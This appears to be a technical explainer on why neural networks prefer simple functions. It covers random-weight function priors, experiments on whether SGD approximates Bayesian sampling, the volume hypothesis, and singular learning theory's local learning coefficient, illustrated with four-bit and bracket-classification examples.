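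In the supplement to that paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain that, without random bias terms, σ = 1 separates an ordered regime from a chaotic one. In the ordered regime (σ < 1), the outputs for different inputs become more alike from layer to layer. In the chaotic regime (σ > 1), small differences between inputs grow until the outputs are unrelated. In the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, each label is an independent fair coin flip, so every function is equally likely.

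The researchers compared σ = 1 with σ = 8, using 100 million random draws for each. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but a random draw nearly always gave a complex function because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones.

To see why, let P(K) be the total probability of all functions with complexity K. The number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), then P(K) grows as 2^(K/2), and a complexity of 40 bits is 1,024 times as likely as one of 20 bits. The measured P(K) was nearly flat at σ = 1 but rose steeply with K at σ = 8.

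The difference persisted after training. Networks that started with σ = 1 generalized much better on simple targets than those with σ = 8, and both did badly on very complex ones. With 64 training inputs, the function that networks with σ = 1 learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while networks with σ = 8 usually learned more complex functions. In a test with 100 training inputs, the two groups' complexities did not overlap, falling below about 70 at σ = 1 and above about 70 at σ = 8.

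Larger tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also generalized worse as σ or the depth increased. This is weaker evidence for the role of P(f), because the weight scale affects the gradients during training as well as the functions that random weights compute.

### Predicting the complexity of trained networks

Mingard and colleagues made a more demanding test by using the random draws to predict what training would find. Bayes' rule says how to update a probability after seeing data. Let S be the training set. If a function must fit every training label, then

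P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. Training data therefore rule functions out but leave the relative odds of the remaining ones unchanged.

To predict an average over many training sets, the researchers needed the chance that a function fits m randomly chosen examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits them with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 5% and m = 64, this is about 4%. Individual functions are too numerous to handle, so they grouped them by complexity and used

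P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

At each level of complexity, they averaged over the five functions that made the fewest errors. Both factors can be calculated without training a network.

They compared the predictions with 1,000 trained networks for each of several targets and training set sizes. They trained the networks with a variant of SGD that more often picks examples the network currently gets wrong, because plain SGD often failed to fit all the labels. The predictions matched the main features of the results at both σ = 1 and σ = 8. Using one function or 50 at each level, instead of five, made little difference. This is much better evidence than the difference in generalization alone, because the same rule worked for both kinds of network.

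However, the rule predicts only the complexity of the learned function, and many functions have the same complexity. It also assumes that training examples are a random sample of the inputs. If someone chose eight of the sixteen four-bit inputs at random, the chance that x₁ and the parity would agree on all of them is 1 in 12,870. When two features both fit every label, the cause is usually a systematic gap in the data. In that case, averaging over random training sets does not help, and the choice between them depends on the prior odds of the particular functions that fit.

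### Architectures that prefer complex functions

The results for tanh networks suggest that not every network has a built-in bias towards simplicity. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested this across many architectures. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of its outputs in three ways. The first was the average frequency of the waves that make up the outputs, weighted by amplitude, the second used polynomials in place of waves, and the third used Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

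They found that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which can be low or high. These components affected it:

| Effect on the complexity of random networks | Components |
|---|---|
| lower | ReLU and similar activation functions, small weights, layer normalization, residual connections |
| none | width, size of the bias terms |
| higher | activation functions such as tanh and sine, large weights, depth, multiplication between internal signals |

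Layer normalization rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. The effects in the table interact. Complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size in networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, but with ReLU units it stayed low at every depth and weight size that the researchers tried. One reason is that scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number only scales its output by the same number, while scaling up a tanh unit's input turns its gentle slope into a steep step.

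Teney and colleagues also designed a network to have no preference for low frequencies. Its parameters are the amplitudes and phases of waves. ReLU networks can still represent complex functions, but this requires precisely adjusted weights. Random draws almost never produce such weights, although gradient descent can find them.

The researchers report that choosing a different activation function or weight size can help a network learn complex tasks such as modular arithmetic, or reduce its reliance on shortcuts. However, matching the architecture's complexity to the target's is not enough for good generalization. Networks with different activation functions produced visibly different patterns even when their complexity scores were similar. A network's preferred level of complexity therefore does not determine which of two equally complex features it will use.

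### The odds in the four-bit example

We can rank the 256 functions that fit the four-bit training set by P(f), the probability that a randomly drawn network computes f. For a perceptron with inputs of ±1 and no bias term, we can calculate this probability exactly.

Flipping the sign of all four bits flips the sign of the output, so it is enough to consider the four training inputs with x₁ = +1. These four vectors are orthogonal to one another, so their outputs are independent when the weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Each output has the right sign with probability 1/2, so a random perceptron fits the training set with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16.

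On a conflict input with x₁ = +1, the output is (a + b + c − d)/2, where a, b, c and d are those four training outputs in some order. All four are positive in a perceptron that fits, so the output follows x₁ unless d is larger than a + b + c. This has a probability of 1/12 for each of the four conflict inputs with x₁ = +1, and it can happen for only one of them at a time. Two thirds of the perceptrons that fit therefore follow x₁ on all eight conflict inputs, and the other third follow it on six.

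Only five of the 256 functions have a probability above zero here, and parity is not one of them. But even this network is sensitive to the scale of the features. As we scale x₁ down towards zero, the share of perceptrons fitting the data that match x₁ on every input falls from 2/3 towards 1/2.

For a network that can compute all 256 functions, the bound does not reliably give the odds of drawing x₁ rather than the parity. Their complexities are 12 and 24 bits, so if the bound were tight for both functions, x₁ would be 2^12 = 4,096 times as likely as the parity with a = 1, but only 64 times as likely with a = 1/2. The bound may also be far from tight for either function, as it seems to be for some parities, and Lempel-Ziv complexity is less reliable for such short strings.

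Knowing the correct odds of x₁ against the parity would not be enough to calculate the probability of x₁, because 254 other functions also fit. The probability of x₁ would be only 28% if each of the other 255 functions were 100 times less likely than x₁, and 80% if each were 1,000 times less likely.

Researchers therefore have to measure the odds for each architecture and input scale by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears among the networks that fit the data. This is practical for four-bit inputs, which allow only 65,536 functions. Mingard and colleagues did this in 2023 with their ten-layer tanh network at σ = 1. Some functions appeared much less often than once in 65,536 draws, the rate at which each would appear if all functions were equally likely.

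## Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling

Whether the bias of randomly drawn networks carries over to trained ones depends on how often training reaches each function. Let P_SGD(f | S) be the probability that SGD, started from random weights and run until it fits every label in the training set S, ends at the function f. The hypothesis is that, for every f that fits,

P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P(f)/P(S)

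The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, in which P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training data. One could sample from it by drawing weights at random and discarding every network that gets a training label wrong, but for most datasets this would take longer than the age of the universe. If the hypothesis is correct, SGD gets nearly the same result quickly, and details such as the learning rate have little effect on which function it finds.

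### An older claim about noise

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) had earlier made a similar-sounding claim about weights instead of functions in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They studied what happens when SGD keeps running at a constant learning rate after it reaches a minimum of the loss. The random choice of batches keeps the weights moving. With the right learning rate, the distribution of these weights resembles the posterior over weights near that minimum.

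One weight is enough to show how this works. Put the minimum at θ = 0, let the loss be hθ²/2, and let each gradient estimate be hθ plus noise of variance s². Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²s², so the variance v of θ settles where

v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²s²

For small η this gives v ≈ ηs²/(2h). If the loss is the average negative log-probability of n labels and the prior is flat, the posterior has variance 1/(nh). The two variances are equal when η = 2/(ns²). With many weights, a single learning rate can match the posterior in every direction only if the noise is equally strong in all directions, and in neural networks it usually isn't.

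The argument assumes small steps, a bowl-shaped loss, noise of constant strength, and a run long enough that the starting point no longer matters. The noise does not stay constant if the network fits every label exactly. With squared error, the gradient on each example is then zero, so the noise disappears and the weights stop moving. Even when the assumptions hold, the result describes only how the weights move around one minimum, not how likely training is to end at a minimum where the network computes x₁ rather than the parity.

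The hypothesis about functions requires the number of starting points from which SGD reaches f to grow with the volume of weights that compute f. It doesn't require a long run or constant noise. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) gives only a heuristic argument for this relationship between starting points and volume. The argument is that if one function takes up 10^20 times as much of the weight space as another, the path SGD takes is unlikely to make up the difference. This argument is weak when the volumes are similar.

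### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard and colleagues tested the hypothesis by estimating both probabilities for the same functions. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined a function as a labelling of 100 fixed test images, so 2^100, or about 10^30, functions fit the training data.

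Estimating P_SGD involved training the network a million times from different random weights, stopping each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counting how often each labelling appeared.

They could not estimate the posterior by drawing random weights, because practically no random network labels 10,000 images correctly. Instead they used a Gaussian process. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, whose covariances depend on the architecture. A standard formula then gives the distribution of the outputs on the test images, given that the outputs on the training images are close to their labels. They drew a million samples from that distribution and used the sign of each output as the predicted label.

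SGD and the Gaussian process posterior largely agreed. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each. Each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only 10^−30. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

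The agreement between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling is impressive, but it amounts to fewer independent agreements than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can predict the probability of a labelling by multiplying 100 probabilities, one for each image. A few difficult images account for most of the errors. Two methods that misclassify the same images at similar rates will therefore agree on the probabilities of hundreds of labellings.

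The neural tangent kernel describes an idealized version of training, in which gradient descent trains an infinitely wide network. In this experiment, this idealized training predicted SGD's results less well than random sampling did. The functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The researchers suspect that the cause is the kernel theory's infinitesimal learning rate.

Convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing gave similar results. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest signal in each small patch, raised the probability of the most accurate function under both methods. The two methods agreed less closely for an LSTM that classified film reviews. Functions found by both accounted for 77% of the optimizer's probability and 54% of the posterior's. With only 2,200 training runs, however, many functions would have been missing by chance.

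Some of the comparisons that use cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, are less reliable. They need a further approximation that tends to underestimate the posterior probabilities, so the researchers rescaled its results, by a factor of 3.59 for the digits and about 115,000 for the film reviews. Those comparisons can support the ranking of the functions but not their absolute probabilities.

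### What the optimizer changes

The posterior depends on the architecture, the data and the distribution of the starting weights. It does not depend on the batch size or the optimizer, so any effect of these on the trained networks counts against the hypothesis. The average test errors on the digits, all for the same network trained with cross-entropy, were:

| Optimizer | Batch size | Average test error |
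|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |

Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad are variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each weight. The choice between them changed the error by a factor of up to 2.6. With squared error as the loss, the effect of batch size reversed, and larger batches gave lower errors. Training for another 64 passes after the network had fitted every label brought the probabilities closer to the posterior.

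Mingard and colleagues call the optimizer's effects second-order, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but these effects matter more for a choice between two features. If the posterior favours one feature by 6 to 1 and the optimizer shifts the odds tenfold towards the other, the other feature wins by 10 to 6. The optimizer and the posterior agreed only to within about a factor of ten in the main experiment.

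The agreement also got worse when the data left more functions with similar probabilities. With 20% of the training labels replaced by random ones, SGD had an average test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both found made up 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so most SGD runs ended at functions that the Gaussian process sampling had not found. With 1,000 clean training images instead of 10,000, functions from the Gaussian process covered only about 40% of SGD's probability. These results fit the heuristic argument, which works only when the differences in volume are very large.

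### Guessing the weights

When the training set is tiny, one can avoid the Gaussian process by guessing weights until a network fits the data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called this method guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They drew each weight of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network correctly classified a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes. The networks found by guessing were about as accurate on new images as those trained by SGD. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that don't.

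In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a slide presentation of the work, Chiang, Ni and colleagues explain that they compared only networks with similar training loss after rescaling the weights to a standard size. Without this matching, SGD would do much better than guessing, because guessing mostly finds networks that only narrowly fit the labels. The comparison therefore leaves out one of the main things SGD does, which is to keep reducing the loss after the network predicts the labels correctly.

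Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large, so the network's outputs are large too. As soon as the labels are right, the loss is almost zero and SGD nearly stops, leaving some training images close to the decision boundary. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of zeros and sevens:

| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
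|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | uniform from −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | uniform from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | standard, smaller | 96.3% |

Guessing did not benefit from smaller weights, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change which labels it predicts.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found and that already fitted all the labels. Further training improved accuracy on new images in almost every case. The networks that SGD tends to find are therefore not typical of those that fit the labels, at least with so few examples. Peleg and Hein also object that Mingard and colleagues' approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Their own results weaken this objection a little, since the accuracy of guessed networks hardly changed with width. The accuracy of SGD-trained networks did improve with width, which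 random sampling cannot explain.

### More training examples

The number of guesses needed grows so quickly with the training set that 32 examples is close to the limit. Physicists have methods for estimating volumes that are too small to hit by chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used one from molecular simulation in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They call the logarithm of this volume entropy. Across four tasks, the typical networks at low training loss generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD, and the advantage was larger in narrower networks.

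This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the difference lies in the amount of data, and tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from ten classes. To make the volumes countable, they allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1. Their method walks at random through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps an estimate g of how many settings have each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It accepts a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

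min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

After each step, the walk raises the estimate for the combination it has reached, which makes it less likely to return there. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took about 27 days.

These are the test accuracies for their base network on MNIST. The figure for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training label.

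| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent on all images | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's lead over sampling fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. This supports the suggestion, but the lead narrowed partly because both methods are approaching 100% accuracy. Gradient descent made 58% as many errors as sampling with 30 images and 46% as many with 600, so by this measure its advantage grew. For SGD, the same ratio rose from 62% to 73%, so its errors did move closer to those of sampling. The trend also has exceptions, such as a deeper network on MNIST, where gradient descent's lead rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

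Gradient descent on all images has no noise from random batches, yet it beat SGD in all three rows, so batch noise doesn't explain training's advantage here. Networks with only two possible values for each weight may behave differently from ordinary ones, and 600 images is still a small dataset.

The studies disagree about how well random sampling works in larger networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that random sampling generalizes worse than gradient descent in matrix factorization when the model is wide enough. Matrix factorization is a simple model that multiplies several weight matrices together to fill in the missing entries of a table.

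| Study | Networks | Sampling with more width | Sampling with more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | ordinary image networks, at most 32 examples | almost unchanged | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | weights of ±1, at most 600 examples | mostly better | mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | matrix factorization | worse | better |

With results this varied, the volume hypothesis looks less like a general law than a property of some architectures and amounts of data.

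### Why average accuracy does not settle the choice of feature

All of these experiments measure accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images, so two methods can score equally even if their networks use different features. Networks with equal accuracy can also differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by their entropy with networks trained by the optimizer AdamW, on arithmetic problems on which both had learned to generalize. After both had memorized some new noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones kept about 75%.

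The main theorem about random sampling has the same limitation. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, given that it fits n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can also compute the target, the large network's error rate on new inputs is, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

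wdWD/n

The small network fits inside the large one in many ways, and in each of them the weights can vary without changing the function much. A simple target therefore takes up a large volume of weight space. For w = 4, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, the numerator is 4,000, while the large network has more than 40,000 weights.

In the theorem, new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. In the four-bit example, that distribution never produces a conflict input, so the network's error rate as the theorem defines it would be zero whichever feature the network followed. The theorem explains why a random network that fits the training data tends to be accurate, but it cannot predict which feature the network uses.

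Scimeca and colleagues addressed this question more directly, because each cue in their training images identified the class perfectly. Networks still preferred some cues to others, including colour in images of simple shapes and ethnicity in photographs of faces. They found that solutions based on the preferred cues lay in flatter parts of the loss surface, where changing the weights raises the loss more slowly, and were far more abundant in the weight space. They attributed this abundance to the low Kolmogorov complexity of those cues.

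This is direct evidence that the feature a network uses is associated with the volume of weights. Flatness alone would be weaker evidence, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the same function look arbitrarily flat or sharp. But an association doesn't establish the sampling hypothesis, which predicts how often networks should learn to use each cue. If colour-based solutions make up 90% of the volume of weights that fit the training data, about 90% of training runs should produce one.

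### The posterior for the four-bit example

The four-bit example is small enough to calculate the prediction exactly for an infinitely wide network. The network's output is a sum of the sixteen products of bits, each multiplied by its own coefficient. With the exponential kernel from the kernel calculation, random weights make these coefficients independent and normal with mean zero. The coefficient of a product of k bits has variance μ_k, the product's weight in the kernel: μ₀ = 1.13, μ₁ = 0.277, μ₂ = 0.068, μ₃ = 0.0166 and μ₄ = 0.0041.

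On the training inputs, x₁x₂x₃x₄ = 1, so each product of bits equals the product of the remaining bits. The sixteen products therefore form eight pairs, and the labels fix only the sum of the two coefficients in each pair. This sum must be 1 for x₁ and x₂x₃x₄, whose coefficients are a and b, and 0 for each of the other seven pairs. On a conflict input, the two products in a pair have opposite signs, so the output depends on the difference between their coefficients.

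Given that a + b = 1, the difference a − b is normal with

mean (μ₁ − μ₃)/(μ₁ + μ₃) = 0.887 and variance 4μ₁μ₃/(μ₁ + μ₃) = 0.063

The mean is the same as the output of the minimum-norm fit. The other pairs have differences with mean zero, but they add to the variance:

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Variance from each |
|---|---|---|
| one bit with the other three | 4 | 0.063 |
| two bits with the other two | 3 | 0.136 |
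| the constant 1 with all four bits | 1 | 0.016 |

The total variance is 0.67, so the standard deviation is 0.82. The output on a conflict input is therefore 0.887x₁ plus normal noise with that standard deviation, and it has the same sign as x₁ with probability about 86%. Only about 30% of the sampled networks follow x₁ on all eight conflict inputs.

Most of this variation is unrelated to the parity. The pair x₁ and x₂x₃x₄ contributes less than a tenth of the variance, and the coefficient a stays close to its mean of 0.943, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Three fifths of the variance comes from products of two bits. For example, 0.3x₁x₂ − 0.3x₃x₄ is zero on every training input, so adding it doesn't change the fit to the labels, but it adds 0.6 or −0.6 on every conflict input. Some of these networks would therefore seem to rely partly on the parity if we counted only the signs of their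 outputs, although their coefficients would show that nearly all of them rely on x₁ and add unrelated terms.

Multiplying the first input by a constant c, which made the minimum-norm fit switch to the parity at about c = 0.24, produces a gradual change here:

| Scale c of the first input | Mean output when x₁ = +1 | Standard deviation | Share of outputs with the sign of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 86% |
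| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 72% |
| 0.2 | −0.19 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 0.1 | −0.71 | 0.14 | below 0.1% |

The share rises slightly at first, although the mean falls, because shrinking an input also removes some of the variation.

### When gradient descent samples exactly

For this model, gradient descent samples exactly from the posterior if it trains only the output weights, uses squared error, and starts from output weights drawn from the prior. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work that proved this for linear regression. Training removes the initial error with the smallest possible change to those weights. Suppose a network starts with a = 0.5 and b = −0.1. Their sum is 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the target of 1. Training adds 94.3% of this 0.6 to a and 5.7% to b, in proportion to μ₁ and μ₃, and ends at a = 1.07 and b = −0.07. Repeating this from many random starting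 points gives the posterior distribution of a and b.

Trained networks therefore differ only in what remains of their random starting functions. Halving the starting output weights halves the standard deviation and raises the share of outputs that follow x₁ from 86% to 98%. Doubling the weights lowers that share to 71%, and starting them at zero gives the minimum-norm fit every time. The posterior P(f)/P(S) does not change with this scale because it depends only on the signs of the outputs. Squared error also fixes their size, so the 86% holds only for one choice of scale and is not a general property of the architecture.

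Peleg and Hein found a similar pattern in ordinary networks, where smaller starting weights improved SGD but did not affect guessing. The cause may be partly the same, since a trained network keeps less of its random starting function when that function is small.

The sampling hypothesis thus predicts that networks trained on the same data will differ on conflict inputs, with a spread we can calculate in advance. Testing this on four-bit inputs would take little compute, because random networks fit eight labels often enough to compare them directly with trained ones. The existing evidence is mixed. The networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments relied almost entirely on the linear coordinate, so they could differ little on conflict inputs. Runs on equally complex slabs did differ, but not in the way the Gaussian calculation predicts. If two features have the same variance μ, the coefficient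 of each is normal around 1/2 with variance μ/2, so when μ is small nearly every network should use both about equally.

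## Degenerate solutions and the learning coefficient

If training resembles Bayesian sampling, it should favour solutions whose neighbouring weight settings fit the data almost as well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how strong this preference becomes as the number of training examples grows. It measures simplicity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is low when a solution's weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much. Researchers can estimate the LLC near a single trained network, whereas measuring the function prior P(f) takes a huge number of random networks.

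### Flat directions

A solution is degenerate if its weights can move in some direction without changing the loss. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, gives the example of doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it, which leaves the output unchanged. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that if all the weights out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights into it can take any value.

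Every ReLU network has the first kind of freedom, so that freedom cannot explain why training prefers one solution to another. The second kind depends on the solution. If a function needs only ten of a network's hidden units, the others can have zero outgoing weights, and their incoming weights can then take any value without changing the function. Murfet finds the theory interesting because differences between solutions reflect how each one models the data.

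*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) calls a model singular if more than one setting of its weights minimizes the expected error, or if the error has no curvature in some direction at a minimum. Neural networks are singular, so the standard large-sample statistical formulas, which assume a single bowl-shaped minimum, do not apply to them.

### How volume shrinks with the loss tolerance

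Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction, and c is a constant. Halving ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ). *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) therefore describes λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify weights with half the remaining error.

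Two losses with two weights each show the difference between a regular solution and a degenerate one. The bowl w₁² + w₂² has a single minimum. The valley (w₁w₂)² is zero wherever either weight is zero, so its minima form two crossing lines. The table gives the share of the square from −1 to 1 in which the loss is at most ε:

| Tolerance ε | Bowl w₁² + w₂² | Valley (w₁w₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
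| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

In the bowl, the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. In the valley, the region has area 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A bowl-shaped minimum with d weights has λ = d/2. Each direction that is completely flat lowers λ by 1/2, and a direction in which the loss grows as w⁴ contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2.

Unlike ordinary measures of flatness, the LLC cannot distinguish a wide bowl from a narrow one. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, although the second is much steeper, because steepness affects only the constant c. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that changing the coordinates used to describe the weights can change the curvature but not the LLC.

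### Trading loss against degeneracy

Let L(w) be the average negative log-probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct labels, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). After n examples, the Bayesian posterior for w is proportional to the prior density times exp(−nL(w)). We integrate the posterior over a region around a solution to find that region's posterior probability.

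Weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, while those within 1/n contribute almost fully. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL) V(1/n), where L is now the loss of the solution itself. Since V(1/n) is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe's theorem makes this precise. The terms left out here are −(m − 1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows, which includes the effects of c and the prior. The posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F), so for two solutions A and B,

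log odds of A over B ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If both solutions have the same loss and A's LLC is lower by 1.5, the odds in favor of A at n = 1,000 are 1,000^1.5, or about 31,600 to 1, and they keep growing with n. When two features each predict the labels perfectly, a network can bring the training loss close to zero with either one, so with enough data the theory predicts a near-certain preference for the solution with the lower LLC.

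If A's loss is 0.01 nats per example higher than B's, the odds still favour A by 75 to 1 at n = 500, but only by 1.4 to 1 at n = 1,000. The preference reverses near n = 1,040, and at n = 2,000 the odds are about 5,400 to 1 for B. A fixed difference in loss always outweighs a difference in learning coefficient at large enough n, because n grows faster than log n. This agrees with Paren's two-feature experiments, in which networks learned the more predictive feature when they had enough data.

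The omitted terms matter when the gap in λ is small. At n = 1,000, a gap of 0.1 gives odds of only 2 to 1, which a modest difference in c could reverse.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for an ordinary network, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained solution w*. They use

λ ≈ nβ (average of L(w) − L(w*))

where the samples follow a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2). The second term keeps the samples close to w*, and the theory recommends a β of about 1/log n. The usual sampler is gradient descent with random noise added at each step.

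The formula works because each direction with bowl-shaped loss adds 1/2 to the estimate on average, while a flat direction adds nothing. The steepness of the bowl doesn't change this amount, because the samples stay closer to the minimum in a steeper direction, which exactly compensates for the steepness.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (*From Global to Local*, 2025) note that existing proofs that such samplers converge rely on assumptions that degenerate losses probably violate. In some degenerate cases, simple samplers provably diverge. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together and have a known LLC. The samplers recovered useful local information in networks with up to about 100 million weights, and a version that adapts the step size for each weight did best. No such check exists for Transformers, so comparisons between their estimated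 LLCs are probably more reliable than the absolute values.

### Two rules for classifying brackets

A good test of the theory needs two solutions that fit the same data but differ in their LLCs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained Transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit every training string:

- Nested accepts a string if each closing bracket closes an earlier opening bracket and none remains open at the end.
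- Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, in any order.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `()))`. They disagree on `))((`, which has equal counts but is not nested. Such strings are the conflict inputs, and Li and colleagues kept all of them out of training. Equal-Count accepts every conflict input and Nested rejects every one, so the share a network rejects measures its reliance on Nested.

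They trained 270 networks with different settings and random seeds, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. On the conflict strings, most networks followed either Nested or Equal-Count fairly consistently. One-layer networks never learned Nested, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each training step, favoured Equal-Count in networks with one or three layers but Nested in networks with two.

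The LLC might explain this, because the same rule can have a different LLC in each architecture. A ranking of the two rules that ignores the architecture cannot explain it.

### Changing the rule by changing the data

Wang and Murfet used the LLC to control which rule the networks learned. The LLC depends on the training data because the loss does. For a given solution, they estimated each training string's susceptibility, which is how much the LLC would change if that string were slightly more common in the data. They did this by sampling network weights near the solution, without retraining.

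They measured 1,024 training strings on 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They then compared the three networks that rejected the most conflict strings (about 91% each) with the three that rejected the fewest (11%, 0.1% and none). Two kinds of string stood out:

- Almost nested strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`. Giving them more weight should raise the LLC of Nested.
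- Almost equal strings have counts that differ by two, and closing brackets are in the lead for at least as much of the string as opening ones. Giving them more weight should raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

Both rules reject almost nested and almost equal strings, so the labels of extra copies do not favour either rule. The original data had 200,000 strings, and both rules accept half of them. For the dataset Almost Nested, Wang and Murfet removed 36,600 of the rejected strings and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 rejected strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings.

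They checked the LLCs on 15 of the existing networks, then trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

| Training data | LLC of Nested solutions | LLC of Equal-Count solutions | Average share of conflict strings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 31.0% |
| Almost Nested | much higher | almost unchanged | 0.4% |
| Almost Equal | much lower | slightly lower | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained on Almost Nested learned Equal-Count. The other two averages only roughly indicate how many networks learned each rule, because some networks are not fully consistent with either rule. If every network had followed one rule completely, about 31 of 100 would have learned Nested from the original data, and about 50 of 100 would have learned it from Almost Equal.

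The Almost Nested experiment confirmed both the predicted change in the LLC and its predicted effect on training. Almost Equal also had the intended effect on training, but it lowered the LLCs of both Nested and Equal-Count, whereas Wang and Murfet had expected it to raise Equal-Count's. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for estimates that assume tiny changes. Nested's LLC still fell further than Equal-Count's, which shifted the difference in favour of Nested, as the theory requires.

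These results do not show that the LLC caused the networks to switch rules. Almost nested strings break the nesting rule only at the end, which makes them hard for a network that has learned this rule imperfectly. Extra copies may instead have made Nested slower to learn. The comparison did not include a dataset with an equally large but arbitrary change, which would have helped to test this.

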